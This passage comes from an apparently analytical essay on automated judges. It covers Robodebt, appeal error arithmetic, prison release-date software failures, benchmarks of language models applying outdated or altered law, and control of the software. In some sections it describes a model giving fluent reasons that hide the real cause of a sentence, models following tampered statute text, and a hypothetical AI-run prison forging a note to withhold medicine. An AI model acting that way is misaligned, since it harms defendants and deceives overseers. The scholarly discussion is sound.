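Most of the scheme's reviews came after officials could have known better. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 in a programme that began in early 2017, and 247,459 in one that began in October 2018. The two later programmes account for about 81% of the reviews, though not every review led to a debt. In total, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

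In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. The following year it settled a class action and cut the affected debts to zero, according to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Compensation took much longer. The inquiry uncovered new evidence, the Federal Court set aside the original settlement, and Beach (2026) approved a new one in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* on 23 June 2026, more than nine years after Carney's first ruling.

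Criminal appeals have advantages that Carney lacked. Higher criminal courts usually sit in public, with the prosecution present, and their rulings bind the courts below. An official would find it much harder to ignore a published judgment than a private decision in a single welfare case. Robodebt shows that a reversal may achieve very little if it is private, binds nobody in later cases and leaves the losing party free to carry on. It does not show that courts are powerless against software, since public litigation eventually ended the scheme.

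Those conditions could recur in criminal justice, especially for minor offences. When English magistrates set aside an automatic online conviction, for example, their decision creates no precedent. A ministry could lose hundreds of such cases one at a time without having to defend its software before a higher court.

### How many errors remain

A simple formula shows how little individual appeals can achieve against a systematic error:

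errors left = N × e × (1 − a × c)

Here *N* is the number of decisions and *e* is the share that are wrong, so *N × e* is the number of wrong decisions. A share *a* of these are appealed, and appeal courts correct a share *c* of those. Appeals therefore correct a share *a × c* of the wrong decisions and leave the rest uncorrected.

Suppose an automated judge makes 100,000 decisions and 2% are wrong. If a tenth of the 2,000 people affected appeal and half of them succeed, the courts correct 100 decisions and 1,900 errors remain. Better appeal judges could correct at most 100 more, because the other 1,800 people never appealed.

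Now suppose that all 2,000 errors come from one fault, and that the first successful appeal triggers a search of the records. If the search finds 80% of the affected decisions and the courts correct them, 400 errors remain. The search corrects fewer errors if they have different causes. If half of them share the fault and the other half are unrelated, 200 of the shared-fault errors remain after the search and 950 of the unrelated ones remain after individual appeals, for a total of 1,150.

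The formula also makes appeals look more effective than they are, because it treats *N* as fixed. If nobody repairs the program, next year's 100,000 decisions will contain another 2,000 errors.

The share of people who appeal may be lower than a tenth. In Robodebt, 431 tribunal decisions questioned averaging, about one for every 1,000 people from whom the government unlawfully claimed money. Some people may have won earlier, in the department's internal reviews, but Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, publishes no data on these. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry*, a 2025 issues paper, gives several reasons why people might not get past the early stages of review. Witnesses to earlier inquiries reported poor explanations of decisions, conflicting information about review rights, and officials who steered people towards a less formal reassessment. Some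 applicants found the process intimidating.

Appeals can still reveal a systematic error if someone tracks their overall results. According to the council's figures, the share of first-tier welfare appeals in which the tribunal changed the decision rose from 26% in 2022–23 to 49% in 2023–24. Services Australia noted that in 2023–24 the tribunal had ruled on "income apportionment", another of the agency's past methods of calculating income, which turned out to be unlawful. A court authority that saw an automated judge's reversal rate nearly double in a year would have good reason to look for a shared cause.

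### Making one reversal count

Australia has since tried to make such a search more likely. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that agencies identify tribunal cases raising significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important welfare decisions. Parliament replaced the AAT with the Administrative Review Tribunal in October 2024, and Kyrou explains how the new rules might have handled Carney's ruling:

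1. A senior tribunal member notices that the ruling affects many other cases and informs the tribunal's president.
2. The president warns ministers and can ask a separate council to investigate.
3. The president sends the next suitable case to a senior panel, where the department has to take part.
4. The tribunal publishes the panel's decision, and most members must consider it in similar cases.

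Kyrou is confident that these measures together would stop another Robodebt. He acknowledges that the department could avoid a panel decision by offering the applicant a good settlement. But the president could still tell ministers and the council about the fault.

An event soon after the reform gives some reason to doubt his confidence. In August 2024, a decision by the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating debts affected by income apportionment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that on 23 October, nine days after the new tribunal opened, the department announced that it would continue with its own interpretation of the law. The department was at least open about its position, and the legal question may be difficult. Still, the new arrangements had not made a tribunal's ruling decisive for cases that nobody had appealed.

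The new tribunal has no power over the software itself. The Royal Commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body able to audit them, and the government accepted all its recommendations at least in principle. In March 2026 the member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for such a framework, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

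A statute on automated judges could require the deployer, whenever a court overturns an automated decision, to find the cause of the error, search for other cases with the same cause and report the results to the court by a deadline. Doing all this after every reversal would be expensive, since many reversals result from evidence that the software never had. A quick initial check could separate those reversals from ones caused by faults that are likely to recur.

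### What an appellant needs

To challenge a decision, a defendant needs to know why she lost, what information the system used about her and how it used that information to reach the result. A Robodebt recipient typically received an income figure and had to disprove it. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so she might need payslips from several years earlier. If she still had them, she could correct a wrong figure, but she could hardly object to income averaging if nobody had told her that the department used it.

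#### Secret methods

A private developer may refuse to reveal its method because competitors could copy it. The developer of the risk score in State v. Loomis, a Wisconsin sentencing case, treated its method as a trade secret. Such secrecy means a defendant has to persuade a court that a calculation is wrong without seeing it.

The Royal Commission recommended that government departments make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent expert scrutiny. The case for disclosure is stronger in a criminal court, because the state is using the method to punish someone. A judge could protect a genuine trade secret by letting the defendant's expert inspect it under a duty of confidence. A ministry could also refuse to buy software that the defence can't examine. Developers might charge more or decline to bid, but the ministry can settle the terms of access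 before it signs a contract, while a defendant has no bargaining power.

Disclosure helps most when the system follows coded rules. With a language model, the right to run the system may be more useful than the right to read its weights. An expert could enter the defendant's file again with one fact changed, such as his address, and see whether the sentence changes too.

#### Reasons that may not be the cause

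An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led to the result. A language model's reasons may be fluent without being faithful. Suppose a model sentences a man to jail and cites his previous convictions, but the expert finds that the sentence changes to a fine when she enters an address in a richer district. The convictions may have played some part, but the stated reasons omit the address, which made the difference.

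An unfaithful explanation can lead an appeal court to correct the stated reason for a sentence and leave the actual cause in place. If the court rules that the model gave too much weight to previous convictions, the developer will adjust how the model treats them, but people from the poorer district will go on receiving harsher sentences.

*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues that an AI judge built on statistical correlations cannot give reasons that justify its judgments, however accurate it becomes. The paper imagines a Martian who can predict every human judgment, word for word, from the position of every particle in the universe, and a "syntax monster" that can do the same from patterns in earlier texts. If either orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings and Tom asks why, the Martian can only describe particles and the monster can only describe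 patterns of words. Their answers explain how they predicted the judgment, but Tom wanted to know what justifies taking his money.

The law professor Eugene Volokh would disagree. Tasioulas's *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* describes Volokh's proposal that AI could replace judges if a panel of expert lawyers found its judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges. On this view, an AI judge follows the rules if its opinions persuade such observers that they are consistent with the rules. Volokh can also point out that the reasons human judges give don't always reflect what influenced their decisions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi himself mentions research that seems to link harsher sentences to judges not having had lunch, a factor that judges don't include in their written reasons.

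Volokh's test, which judges a system by the quality of its opinions, has some merit in a single case, because a defendant who receives a correct and well-argued judgment has less to complain about than one who receives an honest mistake. But it is a poor test of whether an appeal will prevent the next error. An opinion can persuade a panel that a defendant's sentence was right without revealing that a different address would have changed it. To find that out, the panel would have to test the system on many altered files, which goes beyond Volokh's test.

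Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection applies only to automated judges that work by correlation. The decision of a program of coded rules can be traced to the regulation it applied. His argument is also philosophical, so an appeal court would still need tests of the actual model to learn how often its reasons are unfaithful.

### Human rehearing on request

A legislature could avoid many of these difficulties by providing for human rehearing, in which an automated decision stands unless a party asks for a human judge to decide the case afresh. The defendant would not have to identify an error in the software, so secret methods and unfaithful reasons would matter much less to her.

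European data protection law offers a weaker protection than appeal to a human court. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, and to obtain human intervention. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* objects that no guidance exists on how to judge the quality of the human review. If an official glances at the screen and confirms the result, that might count as human intervention, but it would not be a rehearing.

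The value of this right depends on its details. The judge should be able to hear new evidence, as the Australian tribunal can. She should preferably reach her own view before seeing the automated decision, because people often review an algorithm's output badly, as Solove and Matsumi (2024) point out. The request should be free and simple. A legislature must also decide whether the judge may impose a heavier sentence than the machine did. If she may, some wrongly convicted people will pay the fine rather than risk an appeal.

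The main drawback of rehearing cases is that it takes up judges' time. If 5% of 100,000 defendants asked for a rehearing, the courts would have 5,000 cases to hear. The savings from automation therefore depend on most people accepting the result, which gives the ministry a reason to make requests difficult. Rehearing also doesn't help people who don't ask for it. And a judge who decides a case afresh doesn't have to work out why the software went wrong. A court could therefore rehear thousands of cases without finding a shared fault, unless somebody compared the judges' decisions with the software's.

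### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

The legal scholar Aziz Huq examines four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and concludes that none supports it. The first is that humans might be more accurate across the whole population. The second is that the people affected might have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons. The third is that machine decisions might be too poorly reasoned or too little tailored to the individual, and the fourth is that they might harm people outside the case. Huq prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would also cover concerns about fair procedure, privacy and discrimination.

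In its narrow statistical sense, calibration means that predicted risks match what happens. If a score gives 1,000 released defendants a 30% chance of reoffending, about 300 of them should reoffend. An appellant relying on Huq's right would challenge the instrument as a whole and would not have to show that it was wrong about her.

Huq bases his case partly on developers' ability to improve machines. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he argues that a right to a human decision might obstruct such improvements, and that there is no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to remedy. He accepts that machines may be unable to match humans at some decisions and does not propose replacing human officials everywhere.

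Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* makes a good argument against relying on individual appeals, using school grades as an example. If mostly wealthy parents appeal, and their children deserved the low grades, human reviewers may raise correct grades by mistake. Appeals would then increase the number of errors.

The earlier formula leaves out the possibility that appeal courts overturn correct decisions. In the example, 98,000 of the 100,000 decisions were correct. If appeal courts wrongly overturned just 0.2% of those, they would create 196 new errors while correcting 100 old ones, and the total would rise from 2,000 to 2,096. These inputs are invented too, and in a criminal court some errors are worse than others. Most people would accept several wrongful acquittals in train fare cases to prevent one wrongful conviction.

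Robodebt supports Huq's focus on the instrument. A test comparing averaged income with real payslips for a few hundred people would have exposed the method's flaw more clearly than hundreds of private hearings did. But Robodebt also shows that an error can last for years even when it is technically easy to fix. A right to a well-calibrated machine is valuable only if a claimant can get the evidence to prove poor calibration and a court can order the owner to correct the machine.

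The right is also easier to apply to bail than to guilt. A court can check predictions of reoffending against later records, at least for the defendants it released, but it has no comparable record of who was really guilty. A developer could measure how often the software agrees with human judges, but a program that copied all the judges' mistakes would get a perfect score.

Even an excellent tool can be wrong about an unusual person. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, a 2022 paper, proposes that people should be able to insist on being treated as exceptions. Whether a rule respects this right would depend on how fully it considers the individual, how uncertain its prediction about her is and how much harm a mistake would do. A 2% error rate might therefore be acceptable for small fines but not for prison sentences. Solove and Matsumi argue that automated decisions often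 rely too heavily on what can be expressed in numbers, and that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms may never be able to handle.

Huq would presumably reply that developers can give a better machine more information about each person. This is sometimes true. An online form could easily ask whether the ticket machine was broken, for example. But no developer will think of every question in advance. The man with dementia in the Derby car-insurance case needed someone who could consider a fact the form had not asked about, and a right to human rehearing would give him that. The 433,000 people in Robodebt needed a court that could stop the method from being used.

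## How changes in the law reach the software

A legislature can correct judges without waiting for an appeal by passing a statute, which judges must apply from the day it takes effect. Human judges learn what it says by reading it, usually with help from training courses and the lawyers in front of them. A new statute doesn't change an automated judge's decisions until people have built it into the software, and some of those people will have to decide what the statute means.

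### From statute to release

Suppose a parliament halves the fine for a passenger's "first offence" of travelling without a ticket, starting on 1 March. The change would go through six steps before a rule-based program applied it.

1. Enactment: parliament decides the wording and the starting date. It may leave "first offence" undefined, or allow too little time for the later steps.
2. Interpretation: lawyers in the ministry decide whether "first offence" means the first conviction or the first time an inspector caught the passenger. They do so in private, and may prefer the reading that brings in more money.
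3. Specification: an analyst writes down which records the program must search and what it should do with the results. She may forget about passengers who travelled in February but whose cases come up in March.
4. Coding: programmers write the instructions and settle whatever the specification left open, perhaps without noticing that they have made a legal choice. For a risk score or a language model, the developer would refit, retrain or re-instruct the model instead.
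5. Testing: testers run the new version on sample cases. If they take the correct answers from the specification, they will confirm any mistake it contains.
6. Release: an official, with a regulator's approval if the law requires it, puts the new version into use. If she is late, the program goes on imposing the old fine after 1 March.

Human courts need only the first two steps. A judge interprets the statute herself, in a real case with arguments from both sides, and a higher court can correct her. With software, parliament still controls the first step, but officials and contractors control the rest.

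### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit should be one of the easiest laws to automate. The Oxford Uehiro Centre explains that speeding is a strict liability offence, so the driver's reasons are irrelevant to guilt. A program apparently needs only to compare the car's speed with the limit.

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti ran an experiment with 52 programmers for *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper described in Robohub's *We Robot conference 2 law as algorithm*. They gave the programmers speed data that a sensor had recorded in a car during an hour-long commute. Each programmer worked alone on a program to read the data and issue mock tickets. Some were told to enforce the letter of the law and others its intent. The programs issued very different numbers of tickets for the same drive.

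Part of the difficulty is that speed limits date from a time when a police officer took one reading and wrote one ticket, whereas a sensor takes readings continuously. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes the researchers asking whether every reading above the limit is a separate offence or whether consecutive readings make up a single one. Suppose a sensor takes one reading per second and a driver exceeds the limit for ten minutes in total, spread over 20 stretches of road. A program that counts every reading would issue 600 tickets, and one that counts each stretch as a single offence would issue 20. A program that allows a small margin, as many police officers do, might issue none. A legislature that never imagined continuous measurement has not chosen between these methods.

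The ministry could make the programs agree by answering such questions in a detailed specification, but its officials would then be deciding how many offences a driver had committed, which is a question of law. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) found the same problem in the rules for tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers drive and rest. Software enforces these rules automatically and must give an answer in every situation. The regulation is often unclear, so in practice the programmers decide what is legal. The paper argues that legal texts of this kind should be as precise as mathematics, and considers making the algorithm or its implementation the official law.

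Making the program itself the law would remove any gap between the two. An opinion piece in Worldcrunch objects that statutes have democratic legitimacy, whereas code is written by programmers, who can delete a line at any time. A parliament could answer part of this objection by voting on the code and forbidding anyone else to alter it. But few members could read the code, and any bug they missed would become law.

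### Two prison systems

Prisons already use software to calculate release dates. Mistakes in these programs can lengthen or shorten someone's time in prison by months, even though the programs don't convict or sentence anyone and so aren't automated judges. Washington State and Arizona both had trouble with this software when the law on release dates changed.

#### Washington

In July 2002 Washington State's Supreme Court required the Department of Corrections to apply "good time" (time off for good behaviour) earned in county jails to state prison sentences. The department reprogrammed its software, but the new version gave too much good time to prisoners with sentencing enhancements, which are extra terms for factors such as the use of a weapon. As many as 3,200 people left prison a median of 49 days early, according to the Associated Press' *Washington prisoners mistakenly freed early*.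 They made up about 3% of all prisoners the state had released since 2002, according to WGBH's *2 prisoners mistakenly released early now charged in killings* (2016).

In Robodebt, the tribunal's rulings never led to changes in the software. Washington's corrections department did change its software after a ruling, but the change introduced a new fault that went unreported for about ten years. Smithsonian magazine's *Washington State Has Released up to 3,200 Inmates Early* dates the first warning to 2012, when a victim's family did their own calculation and told officials that an offender was about to be released too early.

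Officials then knew about the fault for three years before Governor Jay Inslee announced it in December 2015. Infopackets' *Computer Bug Means 3,000 Cons Get Early Release* reported that he ordered staff to check releases by hand until a repair due the following month. Two former federal prosecutors who investigated for the governor blamed a series of missteps and several employees' failure to prioritize the repair or follow up on it, but found nothing to justify criminal charges. The Associated Press reported that at least two deaths were linked to the early releases.

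Sentence-calculation errors had already plagued a major upgrade of the department's computer system in 2005, according to Northwest News Network's *Hash marks on cell wall don't cut it* (2016), which attributes part of the difficulty to the complexity of the state's sentencing law. About four years after the scandal, the department found another fault, which affected people who had returned to prison after breaking the terms of their release. Because of it, the department had freed at least a dozen people too early or held them too long, and staff had up to 3,500 cases to review, according to O'Sullivan and Brunner's *Corrections agency discovers sentence calculation problem*.

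The Washington case is also a good argument against making code the official law. If the program had been the law, the release dates of all 3,200 prisoners would have been correct by definition, and the victim's family would have had no grounds for complaint.

#### Arizona

Arizona's fault came from a statute, Senate Bill 1310. Before 2019, a prisoner earned one day of credit towards release for every six days served. The new law gave eligible prisoners who took part in rehabilitation programmes three days for every seven. StateScoop's *Report software glitch keeps Arizona inmates eligible for release behind bars* says this could shorten their time in prison to about 70% of the sentence. The arithmetic is simple:

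old rule: days served = sentence × 6/7, or about 86%

new rule: days served = sentence × 7/10, or 70%

A prisoner with a three-year sentence of 1,095 days would serve about 939 days under the old rule and 767 under the new one. If nobody applied the new rule to her case, she could spend an extra 172 days in prison.

The department's software, ACIS, could not do this calculation. The department had spent more than $24 million on it and began using it in November 2019, the year the law passed, according to Futurism's *These people are literally trapped*. On 22 February 2021, the radio station KJZZ reported that hundreds of people eligible for release were still in prison. Department employees told the station that two senior managers had known about the problem since 2019, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The new version of “throwing away the key”* (2021).

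The figure of "hundreds" comes from anonymous employees. Whistleblowers Blog's *Hundreds of Arizona inmates imprisoned past their release dates according to whistleblowers* reports that the department admitted ACIS did not calculate release dates under the new law, but denied holding anyone past their release date. Staff were trying to do the calculations by hand, according to Gizmodo's *Software bug keeps Arizona prisoners behind bars*, so the number of people held too long depended on how quickly and accurately the staff worked.

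In both states, the department could fall back on people who knew how to calculate a release date. A legislature could give the courts a similar fallback by requiring human judges to decide the affected cases until the software can apply the new law. It could also delay the law until the software is ready, but then a slow contractor could hold up the reform.

### Technological-legal lock-in

In common law countries, such as England and the United States, judges develop parts of the law themselves, case by case. In *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, Crootof (2019) warns that automation could slow this process. Rules and decision procedures become harder to change once they are translated into algorithms, an effect she calls "technological–legal lock-in." The common law is already slow to change because it follows precedent, and Crootof fears that this extra barrier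 would make it stagnate and reduce the courts' legitimacy.

Lock-in is easiest to see in a system trained on past decisions. Suppose that each year, as public attitudes have changed, judges have passed slightly lighter sentences for possessing cannabis. A developer trains a program on the last ten years of sentences, and it reproduces something like their average. The trend towards lighter sentences stops, although nobody decided to stop it. If the developer later retrains the program on recent cases, most of the new sentences will be ones the program imposed, so the new version will learn to reproduce the old one's sentences.

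Crootof writes about courts in which humans and AI share the work. A human judge in such a court can still depart from the software's suggestion and start a new line of cases. The danger is greater with fully automated judges, because no human would be there to do this.

There is a reasonable argument for some lock-in on sentencing levels, which parliaments often debate. With lock-in, the law changes only when an elected parliament changes it, which is arguably how a democracy should work. The argument is weaker for the many small questions that no parliament has time for, such as whether a dead phone battery excuses a passenger with an electronic ticket. It also depends on the software applying a new statute correctly and on time, which Arizona's software did not do.

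### Giving the statute to a language model

A language model might make most of the path unnecessary. On 1 March the ministry would add the new statute to the text the model reads, and nobody would have to write a specification or code. The model could also apply a vague phrase to facts that no programmer had foreseen.

The best evidence for this comes from Thailand. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a test built from 1,670 court decisions, which records the version of each statute in force when the court decided. In one case, a woman died with no close family except a sister, who claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. A model given the law in force at the time correctly answered that a sister could not inherit the money. Given the 2015 version, which added siblings to those eligible, the same model answered that she could. The model applied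 the version of the law it was given, as a legislature would want.

The researchers compared 13 models' answers based on the old and current texts of the law. Using the wrong text made no difference when an amendment had changed only the wording, but it lowered scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 when the amendment had changed the rule. So the models responded to changes of substance. But none of them scored above 5.8, even when given exactly the right sections, because they often applied the law badly to the facts. In a separate ranking of 33 models, including several of the strongest commercial ones, the best scored 7.78 when it had to search for the law itself.

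#### Choosing the right version

A judge must also know which version of a statute governs a case. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify it, using Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the old law still governed many disputes that began before then. The researchers gave nine models the facts and claims and asked which provisions applied. Each model's score was the number of provisions it got right, in the right version, divided by the number chosen by the model, the court or both.

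All nine models scored above 0.70 on cases governed by the new code and below 0.25 on cases governed by the old law. Most of their errors came from applying the new code to old-law cases. The models scored at least 88% on a quiz about which statute a provision came from, so a lack of knowledge does not explain these errors. Prompting them to consider when the events happened and whether the law was retroactive helped some models a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from below 0.15 to about 0.5 on old-law cases, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 0.1.

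The same mistake would be worse in a criminal court. If parliament doubles the sentence for an offence, a defendant who committed it the week before should get the old sentence, even if the trial comes after the change. A model that tends to apply the newest law might impose the doubled sentence instead.

Other studies found that models kept applying old law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer systems on 60 problems in Indian contract law. On the ten about a 2018 reform and related developments, ChatGPT got 70% right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%, compared with 80% to 100% on the basic rules of forming a contract. In 31.7% of all 60 problems, Meta AI was wrong while rating its confidence at 9 or more out of 10. Ten problems is a very small sample, and some of the law was unsettled because India's Supreme Court had recalled its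 own ruling on whether the reform covered older contracts. The instructions also required a definite verdict, which may have made the systems less likely to express doubt.

In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) made 31 kinds of change to statutes and checked whether five models changed their predicted judgments accordingly. The models were reliable when a revision should have left the outcome alone, but much worse when it should have altered it. The language models adapted better when only the length of the sentence imposed changed. A tester who sampled cases at random might miss the models' poor performance on revisions that should alter the outcome.

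Some models favour new law and others old, possibly because each tends to apply whichever version is most common in its training data. In China, that might well be the Civil Code by 2026, while most Indian judgments on the contracts in question predate the 2018 reform. None of these studies establishes this explanation, but if it is right, a model would be least reliable just after a statute passes, when almost nothing in its training data mentions it.

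#### Overruled cases and false texts

Courts change the law too, by overruling their earlier decisions. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overruled earlier cases, and asked which cases each opinion overruled. Across 236 examples, the best two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave a complete and correct answer 73% and 71% of the time. GPT-5 did much better on opinions since 1954 (82%) than on those before 1882 (35%), and an automated judge would mostly need the recent ones. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. A model that names the overruled case would still have to stop following it.

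A model that relies on the legal text it is given can also repeat errors in that text. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models European Union legal texts in which they had altered details such as the date a rule took effect. The models tended to follow the false text even when it conflicted with what they had learned in training, and larger models were more prone to this. A human judge who saw the wrong date in a familiar statute might look it up. With a language model, a clerk who uploads a draft bill instead of the final act could change the law the model applies in every court, as could someone who tampers with the file.

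A ministry that used a language model could therefore skip most of the coding, but would need more testing. Its testers would have to write cases whose outcome should change under the new statute, and cases from before it took effect whose outcome should stay the same.

### One misreading in every courtroom

Even a well-tested system will sometimes misread a statute, as human judges do. Suppose 100 judges each decide 1,000 cases under a new statute, and each independently has a 5% chance of misreading it and getting all 1,000 wrong. On average, 5 judges will misread it, producing 5,000 wrong decisions. If one program with the same 5% chance decides all 100,000 cases, the average is also 5,000 wrong decisions, but the program gets either every case right or every case wrong.

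The standard deviation measures how far the total typically strays from the average. For *n* independent judges or programs that each hear *m* cases and have a chance *p* of misreading the statute, it is:

standard deviation = m × √(n × p × (1 − p))

| Who decides the 100,000 cases | Average number wrong | Standard deviation | Chance that none are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent judges | 5,000 | about 2,200 | 0.6% |
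| 5 independent programs | 5,000 | about 9,700 | 77% |
| 1 shared program | 5,000 | about 21,800 | 95% |

The shared program does better in the last column. It has a 95% chance of making no mistake about the statute, whereas 100 human judges almost never all get it right. The average number of wrong decisions is the same for both. But the program also has a 5% chance of making 100,000 wrong decisions at once, which could mean more people wrongly imprisoned than the appeal courts could handle. With independent judges, the chance of even 16,000 wrong decisions is less than one in 10,000.

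Independent judges also make a misreading easier to notice. If five judges read the statute one way and 95 read it the other, lawyers will soon see that similar defendants are getting different results, and someone will appeal. A shared program gives consistent results even when it is wrong. The ministry can fix the program with a single correction, but only after someone suspects an error. In Washington, that took ten years, until a family had reason to check the release date.

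Real judges are less independent than the example assumes, because they attend the same courses and read the same guidance. If the correlation between any two judges' misreadings were 0.1, the standard deviation would rise from about 2,200 to about 7,200, which is still only a third of the shared program's.

A ministry might try to get some of this protection by buying programs from five competing developers. The table's figures for five programs hold only if the programs make mistakes independently, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest they might not. The nine models in that study came from several companies in the United States and China, and all nine wrongly applied the new code to cases under the old law.

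## Who runs the system and who carries out its orders

A judge's prison sentence has no effect until other officials arrest the defendant and lock him up. Alexander Hamilton, in *The Federalist 78* (1788), used this dependence to argue that the courts would be the least dangerous branch of the proposed American government. The legislature controls the money and the executive controls the armed force, while the courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and need the executive even to carry out their judgments.

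An automated judge would depend on others in the same way, as long as humans carried out its orders. But Hamilton also warned that liberty had nothing to fear from the courts alone and everything to fear from their union with another branch. He thought dependence could create that union even if the two stayed separate in name. A court that uses a ministry's software depends on the ministry to produce its judgments as well as to carry them out.

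### Between the sentence and the cell

Suppose a program sentences a thief to six years in prison when the legal maximum is six months. At least three people would normally handle the order before he reached a cell, and each would have some chance of stopping it.

| Person | What she might notice | What she might do |
|---|---|---|
| Court clerk | A sentence above the maximum, a wrong name, a missing verdict | Hold the order back and ask a judge |
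| Police officer | The man at the door is not the man in the warrant, or is seriously ill | Check with the court, or refuse to arrest the wrong man |
| Prison officer | Papers that don't match the prisoner, or an odd release date | Refuse to admit him without valid papers, or query the date |

Their powers vary by country, but none of these people can retry the case. A police officer who thinks a defendant is innocent must normally carry out a valid warrant anyway. These people would probably catch the six-year sentence, but they would miss a sentence that was one month too long or a bail refusal based on a biased risk score.

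The people who carry out the orders may be better at noticing patterns. A prison officer who usually admits two people a month for driving while disqualified, and then admits forty in a week, has evidence of a systematic error that no single defendant has. She might not act on it, however. Prison employees in Arizona reported wrong release dates, but in Washington a victim's family had to report them.

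Refusal also matters when the person giving an order knows it is wrong. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom might not go along. They call this diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce a significant safeguard against tyranny. Nobody should rely on it too heavily, because plenty of officials have carried out unlawful orders, but a would-be dictator can't know in advance who will refuse or tell a journalist.

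### Automating the remaining steps

A court's program could send its orders straight to other programs, which would take a fine from a bank account, activate an electronic tag or add a name to the police's list of people to arrest. Each connection saves time and wages but removes a person who could have questioned the order. If every step up to the arrest were automatic, the defendant might be the first person to learn of the judgment.

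O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to save his eyesight. To make an example of him for a disrespectful remark, the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to withhold the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages for the warden. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner can't sue it, because the statute that permits such suits allows claims only against a "person". The example assumes that the state is immune, and the medical staff aren't liable because the forged note deceived them.

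The example is mainly about compensation, but it also suggests that human refusal is a limited safeguard. The pharmacist could have refused to cooperate, but she had no reason to. People who carry out an automated judge's orders need access to the judgment and the case file, because they can find very little to question in a name and a date on a screen.

There is a good argument for automating some of these steps, because the freedom to refuse bad orders also lets officials ignore good ones. A court that orders a prisoner's release depends on the prison to carry out the order. Arizona's prisoners would have benefited from software that released them on the correct day. A legislature could therefore let software carry out orders that free people or return their money, but require a human to carry out orders that imprison them or take their money. Washington's early releases suggest that this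 rule would need exceptions for dangerous offenders.

### Who can change the program

Whoever hosts, trains and updates an automated judge may be able to influence all its judgments at once. A minister who wants human judges to pass harsher sentences has to get a law through parliament or wait years to appoint new judges. To get harsher sentences from an automated judge, an official might only have to approve a new version of the software.

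Hamilton argued that temporary appointments would destroy judges' independence and make them too obliging towards whoever could reappoint them. An owner who can replace an automated judge at any time has far more power over it than a reappointing authority has over a human judge. The main candidates for ownership are the justice ministry, the judiciary and a private developer.

| Owner | Who could alter outcomes | Who might notice | What the owner might gain |
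|---|---|---|---|
| Justice ministry | Ministers, officials and their contractors | Defence lawyers and auditors, if they can see overall results | More convictions, more income from fines, fewer defeats for the state |
| Judiciary | Senior judges and the courts' technical staff | Trial judges and appeal courts, though senior judges may influence their careers | Tighter control over lower courts, shorter queues |
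| Private developer | Engineers, executives and anyone who buys the company | The court, if its contract gives it access to each version | Contract renewals, sales to other courts, an advantage in its own lawsuits |

Ministry ownership of the software comes closest to the union of judicial and executive power that Hamilton feared. The state is a party to every public prosecution, so if it also ran the software, the same government would accuse the defendant, control the judge and own the prison. A ministry could also bias the program without intending to. If officials test a new version mainly for how quickly it clears cases, they may choose one that convicts too readily.

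A private developer has less at stake in most criminal cases, but it may have a great deal at stake in a few. Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), imagines designers who alter an AI judge on the orders of their superiors, at a company large enough to be a frequent litigant. The Internet Court in Hangzhou, China, which hears disputes about online trade, has close ties to Alibaba. According to Chesterman, in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* (2023), the city was chosen because Alibaba is based there. The court can gather evidence from trading platforms such as Alibaba's Taobao, and it receives "technical support". Chesterman does not report that Alibaba has influenced any judgment, but a trader in dispute with the company might reasonably worry that it could.

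Brazil's courts have built many of their own software tools. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes two of them. The Supreme Court uses MARIA to draft summaries of its opinions, which the justices then edit and approve. VICTOR flags appeals that may raise an issue of general importance, and a civil servant makes the final decision. These tools show that a judiciary can manage its own software without handing it to a ministry, but because they only support decisions, they don't show how a court would run an automated judge.

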